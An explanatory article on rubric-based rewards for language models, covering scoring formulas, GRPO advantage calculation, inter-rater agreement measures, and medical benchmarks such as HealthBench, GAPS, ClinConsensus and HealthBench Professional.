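# Rubrics as rewards for open-ended language tasks in health, writing and law

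## How a rubric turns a written answer into a score and a reward

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and AI researchers now use them to grade the writing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The grader, called the judge, is usually another language model. It checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the results into a score.

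Developers can also use the score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes answers, each answer receives a number (the reward), and training makes the kinds of answer that earn high rewards more likely. A reward computed from a judge's decisions on a rubric is called a rubric reward. Developers adopted rubric rewards for tasks with no single correct answer, such as health advice or legal analysis.

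### Why some answers need a rubric

When a maths problem has a known solution, a program can score the model's final answer without a judge of quality by comparing it with the stored one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, software tests check the code. These are called verifiable rewards. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits them with much of the recent progress in models that reason at length, because a hard rule is difficult to exploit and developers can therefore train against it for longer.

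No such program exists for a parent's question about a two-year-old's fever. Two good replies may hardly share a sentence. One reply may be accurate but omit the warning signs that should send the family to hospital, while another includes them only after eight paragraphs of padding. Wolfe notes that older automatic measures, which counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, tend to track human preferences poorly.

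The established substitute is a reward model trained on human preferences. The developer samples several answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. The reward model learns to give each answer a number, r, that fits those choices. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB)), so a gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring A. The developer then trains the policy with r as the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regards the method as a good way to instil style and other preferences that people find hard to quantify, but calls its reward at best a proxy for the real objective. The method also needs a lot of preference data, and the single label for each choice doesn't record the reasons behind it. Wolfe adds that the reward model can learn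 to favour accidental features of the preferred answers, such as length or formatting.

Direct rating takes less work because nobody has to collect preferences. A judge reads the answer and returns one overall score, often from 1 to 10. But language-model judges tend to favour long answers and answers they wrote themselves, and they may give nearly every answer the same middling score. A score of 7 out of 10 also doesn't show why the answer lost three points.

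With a rubric, the judge decides many small questions about an answer instead of one large one. It can still get them wrong, and the rubric can omit something that matters, so the reward remains a proxy for the answer's quality.

### Kinds of rubric

Rubrics differ in how finely they divide up quality. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one verdict on the whole answer, as in "rate how helpful and safe this reply is". This amounts to direct rating with a description attached, and the survey treats it as a forerunner of rubrics rather than a full rubric. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, perhaps 4 out of 5 for accuracy and 2 out of 5 for clarity. In an atomic rubric, each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no statement, such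 as "The reply tells the parent to seek urgent care if the child is hard to wake."

The boundaries between these types of rubric are not firm. Chen and colleagues classify the rubrics in PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, as analytic. Yet *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) required every criterion to be true or false and to test exactly one aspect of the answer, which is close to the definition of atomic. Not all of its criteria are that narrow. One, worth 10 points, requires the answer to state four named steps, so an answer that states only three earns none of those points.

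Splitting a rubric into smaller criteria does not always improve scoring either, because small questions can make a large omission harder to notice. Chen and colleagues report a finding by Zhang (2026) that, on tasks where completeness matters most, judges who gave one overall verdict using a detailed rubric did better than judges who checked off atomic criteria.

Rubrics also differ in how many prompts they cover. A fixed rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt, while a task-specific rubric is written for one prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the two as the same object with different levels of conditioning on the question. General principles are chosen before anyone has seen the question, and task-specific criteria are chosen in light of it. Rubrics for a whole domain, such as medicine, fall in between.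 A fixed rubric can include "Is accurate and clear". But "Does not recommend aspirin", which matters a great deal for a feverish toddler, has to be written by someone who has read the question and knows the medicine, which makes task-specific rubrics expensive to write.

Chen and colleagues also cite a mathematical result by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that the set completely fails to capture. They use it to argue against single-number reward models, but as they state it, the result also applies to rubrics, which are finite sets of criteria.

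### From criteria to a score

Most rubrics give each criterion a weight. In PRBench, experts first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number within that level's range. The weights run from +10 to −10. A negative weight marks a fault. One PRBench example penalises an answer for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

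An invented rubric for the fever question awards 5 points for naming the signs that call for urgent care, 3 for telling the parent to dose medicine by the child's weight and 2 for advising plenty of fluids. It deducts 4 for recommending aspirin. One reply names the signs and gives the dosing advice, but leaves out the fluids and recommends aspirin.

The first common formula divides the net points by the most that an answer could earn:

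(5 + 3 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 4/10 = 0.40

Akyürek and colleagues use this formula for PRBench's headline scores, following HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. The second formula treats an avoided fault as an achievement. It adds the weights of the good things done and the faults avoided, and divides by the sum of all weights with their minus signs removed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define their training reward this way. The reply did not avoid its one fault, so it gets

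(5 + 3 + 0) / (5 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 8/14 = 0.57

Other replies to the same question show where the formulas part.

| Reply | Net points over positive maximum | Avoided faults credited |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 5 and 3, recommends aspirin | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Earns 5 and 3, no aspirin | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Earns nothing, no aspirin | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Earns nothing, recommends aspirin | −0.40 | 0.00 |

Both formulas rank the four replies in the same order, as they always will for replies to a single prompt. If P is the sum of the positive weights and N the sum of the penalties, the second score equals (P × first score + N)/(P + N). The second scale is higher and more compressed, so an empty page scores 0.29 and the aspirin lowers a reply's score by 0.29 instead of 0.40.

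Published scores therefore mean little unless the reader knows the formula. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same HealthBench answers with both formulas. With the first, the model's score rose from 0.212 before training to 0.308 after, a gain of 0.096. With the second, it rose from 0.474 to 0.539, a gain of 0.065. The training checkpoints ranked in the same order under both formulas. In principle, though, switching formulas could change which of two models has the higher average over many prompts, because the amount of compression differs from rubric to rubric.

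The second formula has the advantage that the score doesn't depend on whether a criterion is worded as a penalty or a reward. Suppose the fever rubric had included "avoids recommending aspirin, +4" instead of "recommends aspirin, −4". The first formula would then give the same reply 8/14 instead of 4/10, though the medical judgement hasn't changed. The second gives 8/14 under either wording. Akyürek and colleagues make this point about an equivalent formula, which they use to compare models on one category of criteria at a time. For a given prompt, some categories contain only penalties, so the first formula has no positive maximum to divide by. The first formula is still used for training. In *MetaRubric* (2026), a training method published in October, avoiding a fault adds nothing and committing one subtracts its weight.

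Benchmarks differ in how they handle negative scores. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets any negative answer score to zero. PRBench keeps negative scores for single answers and applies the floor only to the average over all prompts. If one answer scores −0.40 and another 0.80, the average is 0.40 under the first method and 0.20 under the second. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, has no floor, on the grounds that a wrong answer that adds fabrications is misleading and should count as worse than useless.

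Criteria graded on a scale can also be combined in a weighted sum. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), which trains models on health, writing and legal tasks, first converts the score on every criterion to a number between 0 and 1, so partial credit on a legal point adds a fraction of that point's weight. Some methods, including Rubrics as Rewards, can also give the judge the whole weighted list and ask for one overall number. This is called implicit aggregation, while computing the sum is called explicit aggregation.

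### From a score to a reward

Most of the training experiments with rubrics use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a mathematics model. An earlier method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward for a prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares the policy's answers to the same prompt with one another.

The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (64 in DeepSeekMath's training), and each answer gets a reward. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. To keep the changes moderate, GRPO limits the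 size of each step and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

Suppose four replies to the fever question score 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.09, 0, 0 and 0.09. Their average is 0.045, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.21. The advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The policy becomes more likely to write replies like the first and less likely to write ones like the last, and the middle two have no effect. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the exact size of the advantages depends on how the standard deviation is defined. The other common definition divides by three here instead of four, which gives ±1.22.

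If all four replies had scored 0.5, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects samples with a nonzero advantage until it has enough for an update. A criterion that every sampled answer meets, or that none meets, adds the same amount to every reward and so does not affect the advantages. The policy can learn only from criteria that some of its sampled answers meet and others miss. Direct ratings have the same problem when a judge gives four different answers the same score, such as 7.

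Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 produce the same advantages as the scores above. If the judge's inconsistency accounts for that spread of 0.04, training updates the policy at full strength in an arbitrary direction.

The same division means that the choice between the two scoring formulas makes little difference in GRPO. For a given prompt, the second formula only shifts and compresses the scores from the first. Subtracting the mean cancels the shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the compression, so both formulas give the same advantages. A floor at zero, however, can change the advantages. It gives the same reward to a useless reply and to a useless reply that also recommends aspirin, so training doesn't favor the safer one.

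GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a dangerous sentence in an otherwise excellent reply becomes more likely along with the rest. The original version also averages over the tokens of each answer, so a long bad answer takes a smaller penalty per token than a short bad one. *OR Else* cites a corrected variant, Dr. GRPO, whose developers identified a bias towards longer answers in the original. Some growth in answer length during training may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the rubric.

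### Measuring whether raters agree

All of these numbers depend on decisions of "met" or "not met". Researchers test those decisions by having two raters, human or machine, grade the same answers. For example, two physicians might each check 100 criteria.

| | Physician B: met | Physician B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Physician A: met | 88 | 5 |
| Physician A: not met | 5 | 2 |

They give the same label 90 times, so their percent agreement is 90%. That sounds excellent, but each of them says "met" 93 times out of 100, and two people who did that at random would often coincide. They would both say "met" in 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of cases and both say "not met" in 0.5%, which makes 87% agreement by luck alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters have covered:

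(0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so the physicians did little better than chance. In the table, at least one physician found a criterion unmet in 12 cases, but both did in only 2 of those. If each physician had said "met" exactly half the time, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Macro-F1 also reveals the weakness. It treats one rater as the reference and computes an F1 score for each label, which is twice the number of times both raters gave the label to the same item, divided by the total number of times they used it. That is 176/186, or 0.95, for "met" and 4/14, or 0.29, for "not met". Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.62, so the rare label counts as much as the common one.

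Kappa and macro-F1 use different scales, so their values can't be compared directly. On 101 PRBench tasks, Akyürek and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 as judge agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.605 and a macro-F1 of 0.802, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.589 and 0.813. This suggests that the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed among themselves. Neither measure distinguishes a lenient judge from a strict one. That difference matters in training, because a judge that wrongly marks a criterion as "met" gives the answer reward it hasn't earned.

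The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from a given source. Suppose scores have a total variance of 10, of which 6 comes from differences between cases, 1 from some raters being stricter than others, and 3 from neither. The ICC is then 0.6 for the case and 0.1 for the rater. A small share for the rater does not prove that raters agree, because they may disagree without any of them being consistently stricter, and that disagreement is counted as unexplained variance.

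### Where the method came from

The word "rubric" and the basic idea come from educational measurement. Chen and colleagues trace their definition to Brookhart, a scholar of classroom assessment, for whom a rubric turns a marker's unspoken sense of quality into criteria that another marker can apply. The range from holistic to finely divided scoring also comes from education. Language models can now do the marking, and they can apply thousands of criteria, which no school could have afforded with human markers.

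Within AI, safety researchers were early to use written criteria. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, developers write a short set of principles, called the constitution. A model criticises answers and chooses between them using these principles, and its choices replace human preferences in training. In the terms used above, a constitution is a fixed rubric. Wolfe explains that this appeals to safety teams because guidelines on what a model should refuse change often, and editing a list is much quicker than collecting human preferences again after each change.

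Rule Based Rewards, by Mu and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), moved closer to the current method. Shan and Shao single it out for showing that plain-language rules, which developers can combine freely, can directly supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The paper still dealt with safety behaviour, where a developer can state most of the rules in advance. A fixed list of rules helps much less with the substance of a medical or legal question.

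The practice of writing criteria for individual prompts began in evaluation. G-Eval (2023) used a language model to score text against stated criteria. In TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024), a model writes a separate checklist of yes-or-no questions for each user request, and a judge answers them. The model could then use the checklist to revise its answer without further training. Human graders also agreed with one another substantially more often when Cook and colleagues gave them the checklists.

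## HealthBench and its physician-written criteria for health conversations

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 as an open test of how well language models answer questions about health. It consists of 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message for the model to answer, and 48,562 criteria for grading the answers. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians helped define what to grade, wrote the rubrics and compared the judge's decisions with their own, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*.

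Earlier medical benchmarks mostly used exam questions. MedQA draws on the US medical licensing exam, and PubMedQA requires a yes, no or maybe answer based on a research abstract. An exam question usually states every relevant fact, and a multiple-choice question also includes the right answer among the options. People who write to a chatbot often leave out the most important fact, and the model has to detect the omission.

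Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model judges whether an answer meets it. As in the fever example, an answer's score is its net points divided by the total of the positive points available, but here negative scores are set to zero.

### Themes, axes and consensus criteria

HealthBench labels conversations by theme and criteria by axis. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain both sets of labels in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* before testing a medical assistant made by their own company.

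HealthBench groups its conversations into seven themes. Emergency conversations test whether the model recognises danger and sends the user for care, without sending people to hospital needlessly. In context-seeking conversations, the user has left out information needed for a safe answer, and the model should ask for it. Global health conversations call for advice that fits local diseases and resources, while health data tasks include summarising clinical notes and interpreting lab results. The other three themes test whether the model matches its language to a layperson or a professional, admits uncertainty, and gives a suitable amount of detail. In one conversation from the uncertainty theme, a user demands a final answer about the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. The rubric awards 5 points for hedging and 5 for answering the query and recommending professional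 advice.

The five axes are accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Axes apply to individual criteria, so a single emergency conversation can count towards several axes. A developer can then see, for example, that a model's answers are accurate but omit the next steps. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, an open reimplementation of the test, reports the breakdown by theme and axis only if the user turns this option on.

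Many of the criteria are specific to a single conversation and were written by physicians. Others, called consensus criteria, are general statements that physicians agreed on and OpenAI reuses across conversations. OpenAI collected the 3,671 conversations with at least one positive consensus criterion into a separate test, HealthBench Consensus.

Ravichandran and colleagues give an example from this subset. A clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is "going downhill fast" and that oxygen is still dropping. One criterion awards 5 points for an early and clear emergency referral, and the other awards 5 for staying relevant and not asking for needless context. The assistant suggested a drug regimen and more oxygen but no emergency referral, so it scored 5/10, or 0.5.

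Neither criterion mentions tuberculosis, and both would work equally well for a stroke, so they can be used to compare a model's behaviour across many emergencies. But they wouldn't detect a wrong drug. For that, HealthBench depends on criteria written for the particular case, which may reflect only one physician's judgement.

A third version, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because the leading models of the time scored badly on them, often averaging near zero.

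### One conversation from criteria to score

Ravichandran and colleagues also use an emergency from HealthBench Hard. A clinician is treating a patient with haemophilia, a disorder that stops blood clotting properly, who has a large bleed into a joint. The team has given the missing clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure is still falling and the swelling is getting worse. The clinician isn't sure what to do.

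The assistant advised giving fluids to support blood pressure and continuing factor replacement, with the dose adjusted to the patient's factor levels. It did not tell the clinician to call for help. The published example lists four criteria.

| Criterion | Value | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help (such as 911 or intensive care staff) in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
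| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The positive criteria add up to 25 points, and the answer's net total is −3. Its score is −3/25, or −0.12, which the floor raises to 0.

If the assistant had waited until its last paragraph to tell the clinician to call for help, it would have missed the +10 but avoided the −10, and scored 7/25, or 0.28. The same sentence at the top would have raised the score to 17/25, or 0.68. These weights reflect the medical opinion that, in this situation, a prompt call for help matters more than the exact dose and a late call is worth much less than an early one. Because two criteria cover the same omission, an answer that leaves out the call scores 20 points lower than one that opens with it.

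An answer meets the criterion for fluids just by mentioning them, so one that gave a dangerous volume would still earn the 7 points unless another criterion penalised it. The criterion for factor replacement is stricter. The assistant discussed dosing but earned nothing because it gave no figure.

### What the conversations cover

Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, used software to extract the diseases, symptoms and treatments from all 5,000 conversations, and checked 100 of them by hand. They found that 45% of the conversations name at least one disease, with 3,837 mentions of 674 diseases in total. Allergic reactions are mentioned most often (162 times), followed by dehydration (104) and diabetes (94). The 57 rare diseases have 176 mentions combined, so a model could be unreliable on them and lose little of its overall score.

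Liu and Liu consider this distribution a strength. They argue that MedQA follows the medical curriculum and PubMedQA follows research, while HealthBench reflects what the public asks about. But they also note that most of the conversations are synthetic. If so, the frequent allergies and dehydration may reflect how OpenAI generated the conversations more than what patients want to know. Liu and Liu warn that invented conversations can also lack the odd phrasing, changes of subject and unexpected worries of real ones.

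English accounts for 85% of the conversations, Spanish for 3.8% and Portuguese for 3.5%, with 29 other languages making up the rest. Only 1,030 conversations include the patient's age, and 147 of those are about someone over 65.

The conversations are also short, averaging 107.5 words, and a quarter have 18 words or fewer. Ravichandran and colleagues note that some consist of a single message, although Liu and Liu call the whole dataset multi-turn. The model writes only one reply for each conversation, so HealthBench does not test whether it would recall a warning sign at a follow-up visit or hand a case over safely to a doctor.

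HealthBench also has no record of what happened to patients afterwards. A high score means that an answer contained what physicians thought it should. Studies in clinics are needed to find out whether users would follow the advice and whether it would make them healthier. Ravichandran and colleagues mention one by OpenAI and Penda Health, in which clinicians who used an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That study measured clinicians' work on real cases, which HealthBench cannot do, but fewer errors do not necessarily mean better health.

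OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers. In September 2024, the answers physicians wrote without help scored lowest, but physicians could improve the answers of the models then available by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. The test rewards everything a single written reply includes, so a doctor who would ask one question and then examine the patient gets little credit.

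### Expert judgement and graded evidence

When a physician decides that mentioning fluids is worth 7 points, readers can't tell from the number whether a clinical trial, a guideline or personal habit supports it. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that rubrics written by hand, including those of HealthBench, are subjective and hard to scale, and they propose deriving the criteria from published evidence instead.

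Their system begins with a clinical guideline and related literature. An AI agent restates each question in the form that evidence reviewers use, specifying the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. It then retrieves evidence, writes an answer and extracts criteria from that answer, with citations. The agent is meant to follow GRADE, an established method for rating the certainty of medical evidence. In principle, a doctor who disagrees with a criterion can look up its source.

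The criteria for a good answer fall into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have items. Faults are ranked by potential harm, and a catastrophic error fails the answer regardless of what else it gets right. HealthBench has no such rule, so an answer can lose 10 points for a dangerous omission and still get a respectable score if it earns enough points elsewhere.

The published test set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, all about non-small-cell lung cancer. The method suits this disease well because a detailed guideline exists for it. Much of HealthBench concerns decisions for which a guideline is far less help, such as how many questions to ask a frightened parent or how bluntly to tell someone to go to hospital. An experienced physician can at least recognise when such a decision is handled badly.

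Expert judgement also matters where the evidence is weak. Chen, Sun and colleagues left out clinical scenarios that their evidence did not support at all, and only seven of their 92 questions require reasoning from sparse or conflicting evidence. GPT-5 scored 0.45 on those seven, compared with 0.72 on factual questions. The gap suggests a weakness in the model, though seven questions are a small sample and their criteria also rest on the least evidence. The team also relied on clinicians' judgements to validate its automated method, finding 90% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77.

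So the objection is strongest for criteria about treatments and doses, where a citation would let others check the physician's opinion, and much weaker for criteria about communication.

### ClinConsensus

For the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote criteria that draw on the case, guidelines and local practice. The Alibaba team built 2,500 cases in 36 specialties with the help of 141 physicians. Some cases are original scenarios, while the physicians adapted others from real patients' cases after removing identifying details. The adapted cases bring the benchmark closer to clinical practice than HealthBench, whose conversations are mostly synthetic.

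Every case has 30 criteria, each met or not met. In a pilot, most cases needed between 28 and 32, as shorter lists missed important content and longer ones included minor details. About 42% of the criteria are unique to one case. The team drew others from a bank of 73 consensus criteria on matters such as safety, communication and local regulations.

All 30 criteria count equally, so failing to call for help lowers the score no more than leaving out a minor detail. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting doesn't reflect how serious an error is, and they leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

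Two models judge the answers. GPT-5.1 produces the main scores because it was not trained on this benchmark and is the stricter of the two. The other, Qwen3-8B, is much smaller, and a hospital could run a model of that size on its own computers. It learned from physicians' own decisions. It was trained and tuned on answers from 12 models and tested on answers from 11 others, to find out whether it had learned to apply the criteria or only to recognise familiar styles.

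To decide how many criteria a reasonable answer should meet, Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases. A separate group of physicians then graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%.

The team therefore set a threshold of 10 criteria, below which an answer scores zero. Each criterion met from the tenth on adds 1/21 of the full score, because there are 21 possible results from 10 to 30. An answer that meets 15 criteria scores 6/21, or 28.6%.

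The 11 models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% with the threshold. Much of this difference, about 20 points for every model, comes from the scoring formula, though Zheng and colleagues present it as a persistent gap in coverage. Any answer that meets half of the criteria scores 50% by simple counting and 28.6% with the threshold, a gap of 21 points. The team had also removed every case on which three leading models together scored above 50%, which partly explains the low scores.

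The models met more criteria than the physicians did, even on cases selected to be hard for models and with a strict judge. This doesn't show that the models are better doctors. The physicians presumably wrote what they considered necessary, which covered a third of what their colleagues had listed. Grading against a long list of criteria favors longer answers because they state more things explicitly. HealthBench has the same problem, and OpenAI addressed it in the successor.

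### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI published HealthBench Professional in April 2026, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified health professionals in the US. The benchmark's conversations come from physicians who used the chatbot, some for their ordinary clinical, academic or research work and others for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail. About a third of the final tasks came from red teaming.

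The benchmark covers three uses: care consultations, in which a clinician works through possible diagnoses or treatments; writing and documentation, which includes clinical notes and messages to patients; and medical research, which means finding and combining evidence. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a slide summary of OpenAI's paper, lists 256 consultation tasks, 142 writing tasks and 78 research tasks, which leaves 49 of the 525 tasks unaccounted for.

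At least three physicians worked on every task. The first held the conversation, wrote the rubric and rated the model's response from 1 to 7. Another independently reviewed how realistic and difficult the case was and whether the rubric was sound. In a final phase, a physician resolved any ambiguities and confirmed that the medical content was correct. OpenAI started with 15,079 candidate tasks and selected the final set to make difficult cases about 3.5 times as common. A score of 45 therefore does not mean that a model fails in more than half of ordinary use.

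Criteria still run from −10 to +10, but GPT-5.4 has replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge. OpenAI now multiplies scores by 100 and deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000 (roughly 300 words). A 4,500-character answer is 2,500 characters over, so it loses 5 × 1.47 = 7.35 points.

In OpenMFM's figures, raising the model's verbosity setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters per answer and 3.9 points before the length adjustment. For an answer already past 2,000 characters, the adjustment deducts 3.8 points for that extra length, which cancels almost all of the gain. The adjustment is crude, however, because it deducts the same amount per character for padding and necessary detail. A thorough clinical note may need more room than a reply about a drug interaction.

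### Scores on HealthBench Professional

OpenAI also had a physician in a relevant specialty answer each task, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI tools. OpenMFM reports these results by use.

| | ChatGPT for Clinicians (with GPT-5.4) | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care consultation | 51.0 | about 51.0 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
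| All tasks | 59.0 | 48.1 | 43.7 |

The clinicians' version scores 11 points higher overall than the same model on its own, but hardly any higher in care consultations. Most of the lead comes from writing and documentation, where the score nearly doubles. The product may be much better at clinical documents, and it may also produce them in the form that these rubrics reward. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

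Among the other models in OpenAI's comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.20 36.1. OpenAI wrote the benchmark, supplied the judge and ran the tests, and language-model judges tend to favour their own writing. However, the selection of cases may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because the physicians rated difficulty by how those models had performed. OpenMFM lists this as a possible distortion in comparisons between developers.

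The lead over physicians also depends on the kind of case. On typical cases from ordinary work, the clinicians' version scored 69.0 and the physicians 55.7. On difficult cases from ordinary work, their scores showed no statistically significant difference. OpenMFM describes the physicians' answers as a human upper bound, which is an overstatement because each answer came from one doctor, without the colleagues who would often help with a hard case.

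Newer models have not always scored higher. On HealthBench Hard, Ravichandran and colleagues report scores of 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.40 for GPT-5.1 and 0.42 for GPT-5.2. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5 scored 46.2, GPT-5.2 45.9 and GPT-5.4 48.1, a small gain across several releases. Settings can make a larger difference, and OpenMFM reports that raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from the lowest tested level to the highest added 5.6 to 7.3 points.

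In July 2026 OpenAI reported a length-adjusted score of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. The site cautions that this figure is not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. Anthropic (2026) refers readers to such a card for the capability results of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September. League tables that list both companies' scores in one column may therefore mix two scoring methods. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, an independent ranking, scores both companies' models on a single scale, which differs from HealthBench's. It places Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58, ahead of Sonnet 5.5 with 54.

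OpenAI has also compared models with physicians without relying on a rubric score. In June 2026 it reported that a panel of physicians had compared answers to representative health conversations and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, its free model, above those written by other physicians. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses for qualities including accuracy, communication and completeness. This would be useful support for the rubric results because the physicians judged whole answers directly. But OpenAI had not published the results for outside review, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*.

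## How often physicians agree on the HealthBench criteria

To test HealthBench's judge, OpenAI had physicians grade a large set of answers and published their labels, which also show how often physicians agree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed all 60,896 labels from 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

The labels cover 34 consensus criteria, the general statements that OpenAI reuses across conversations. A physician read a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, and marked the criterion as met or not met. Borgohain and Mariathas call each combination of conversation, answer and criterion a case. There are 29,511 cases, most with two graders and none with more than five. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

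The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. Two graders choosing at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). If every case had exactly two graders, disagreement on 22.5% of cases would give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.36.

### Where the variation lies

Borgohain and Mariathas first looked for the sources of variation in the labels. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and treated each label as the sum of four parts: an overall average, an adjustment for the criterion (some are harder to meet), an adjustment for the physician (some are stricter), and a remainder. They then estimated how much each part varies.

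| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Neither | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Converted to standard deviations, these figures mean that a typical criterion's pass rate is about 17 percentage points above or below the average, and a typical physician's is about 7 points away. Differences in how strict physicians are therefore explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

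Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgement. That overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the answer being graded. If one answer sends a patient to hospital and another doesn't, both physicians may correctly mark the first as "met" and the second as "not met", and this difference is also included in the 81.8%.

The study's other figures give a rough estimate of how much of the variation comes from graders disagreeing. A pair of graders disagrees on about 22% of cases, and when they do, their labels (a 0 and a 1) have a variance of 0.5. Disagreement therefore contributes about 0.11 to a total variance of 0.18, or roughly 60%. Most of that 60% is included in the 81.8%. The rest of the 81.8%, a little over a fifth of all variation, comes from differences between answers that the graders agreed on.

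Borgohain and Mariathas also estimated that the criterion explains between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether graders disagree, depending on the statistical model. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, but graders disagree about them at fairly similar rates. By topic, disagreement ranged from 19.2% for criteria about hedging to 30.0% for criteria about asking for missing context.

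### What predicts disagreement

Most of the obvious factors did not explain why physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model assign each conversation to one of 26 medical specialties, then compared the rate of disagreement between every pair of specialties. None of the 300 pairs differed significantly. Physicians also disagreed about as often on cases in their own specialty as on other cases. However, the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

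Physicians disagreed more over criteria whose wording calls for a value judgement, such as whether advice is appropriate, but this explained only about 1.2% of the disagreement. The lengths of the criterion and the answer had no clear effect.

The researchers then tried to predict which cases would be disputed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model using simple features such as length and wording scored 0.58. One using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, scored 0.485. Neither is accurate enough for a developer to pick out the cases that need a third physician.

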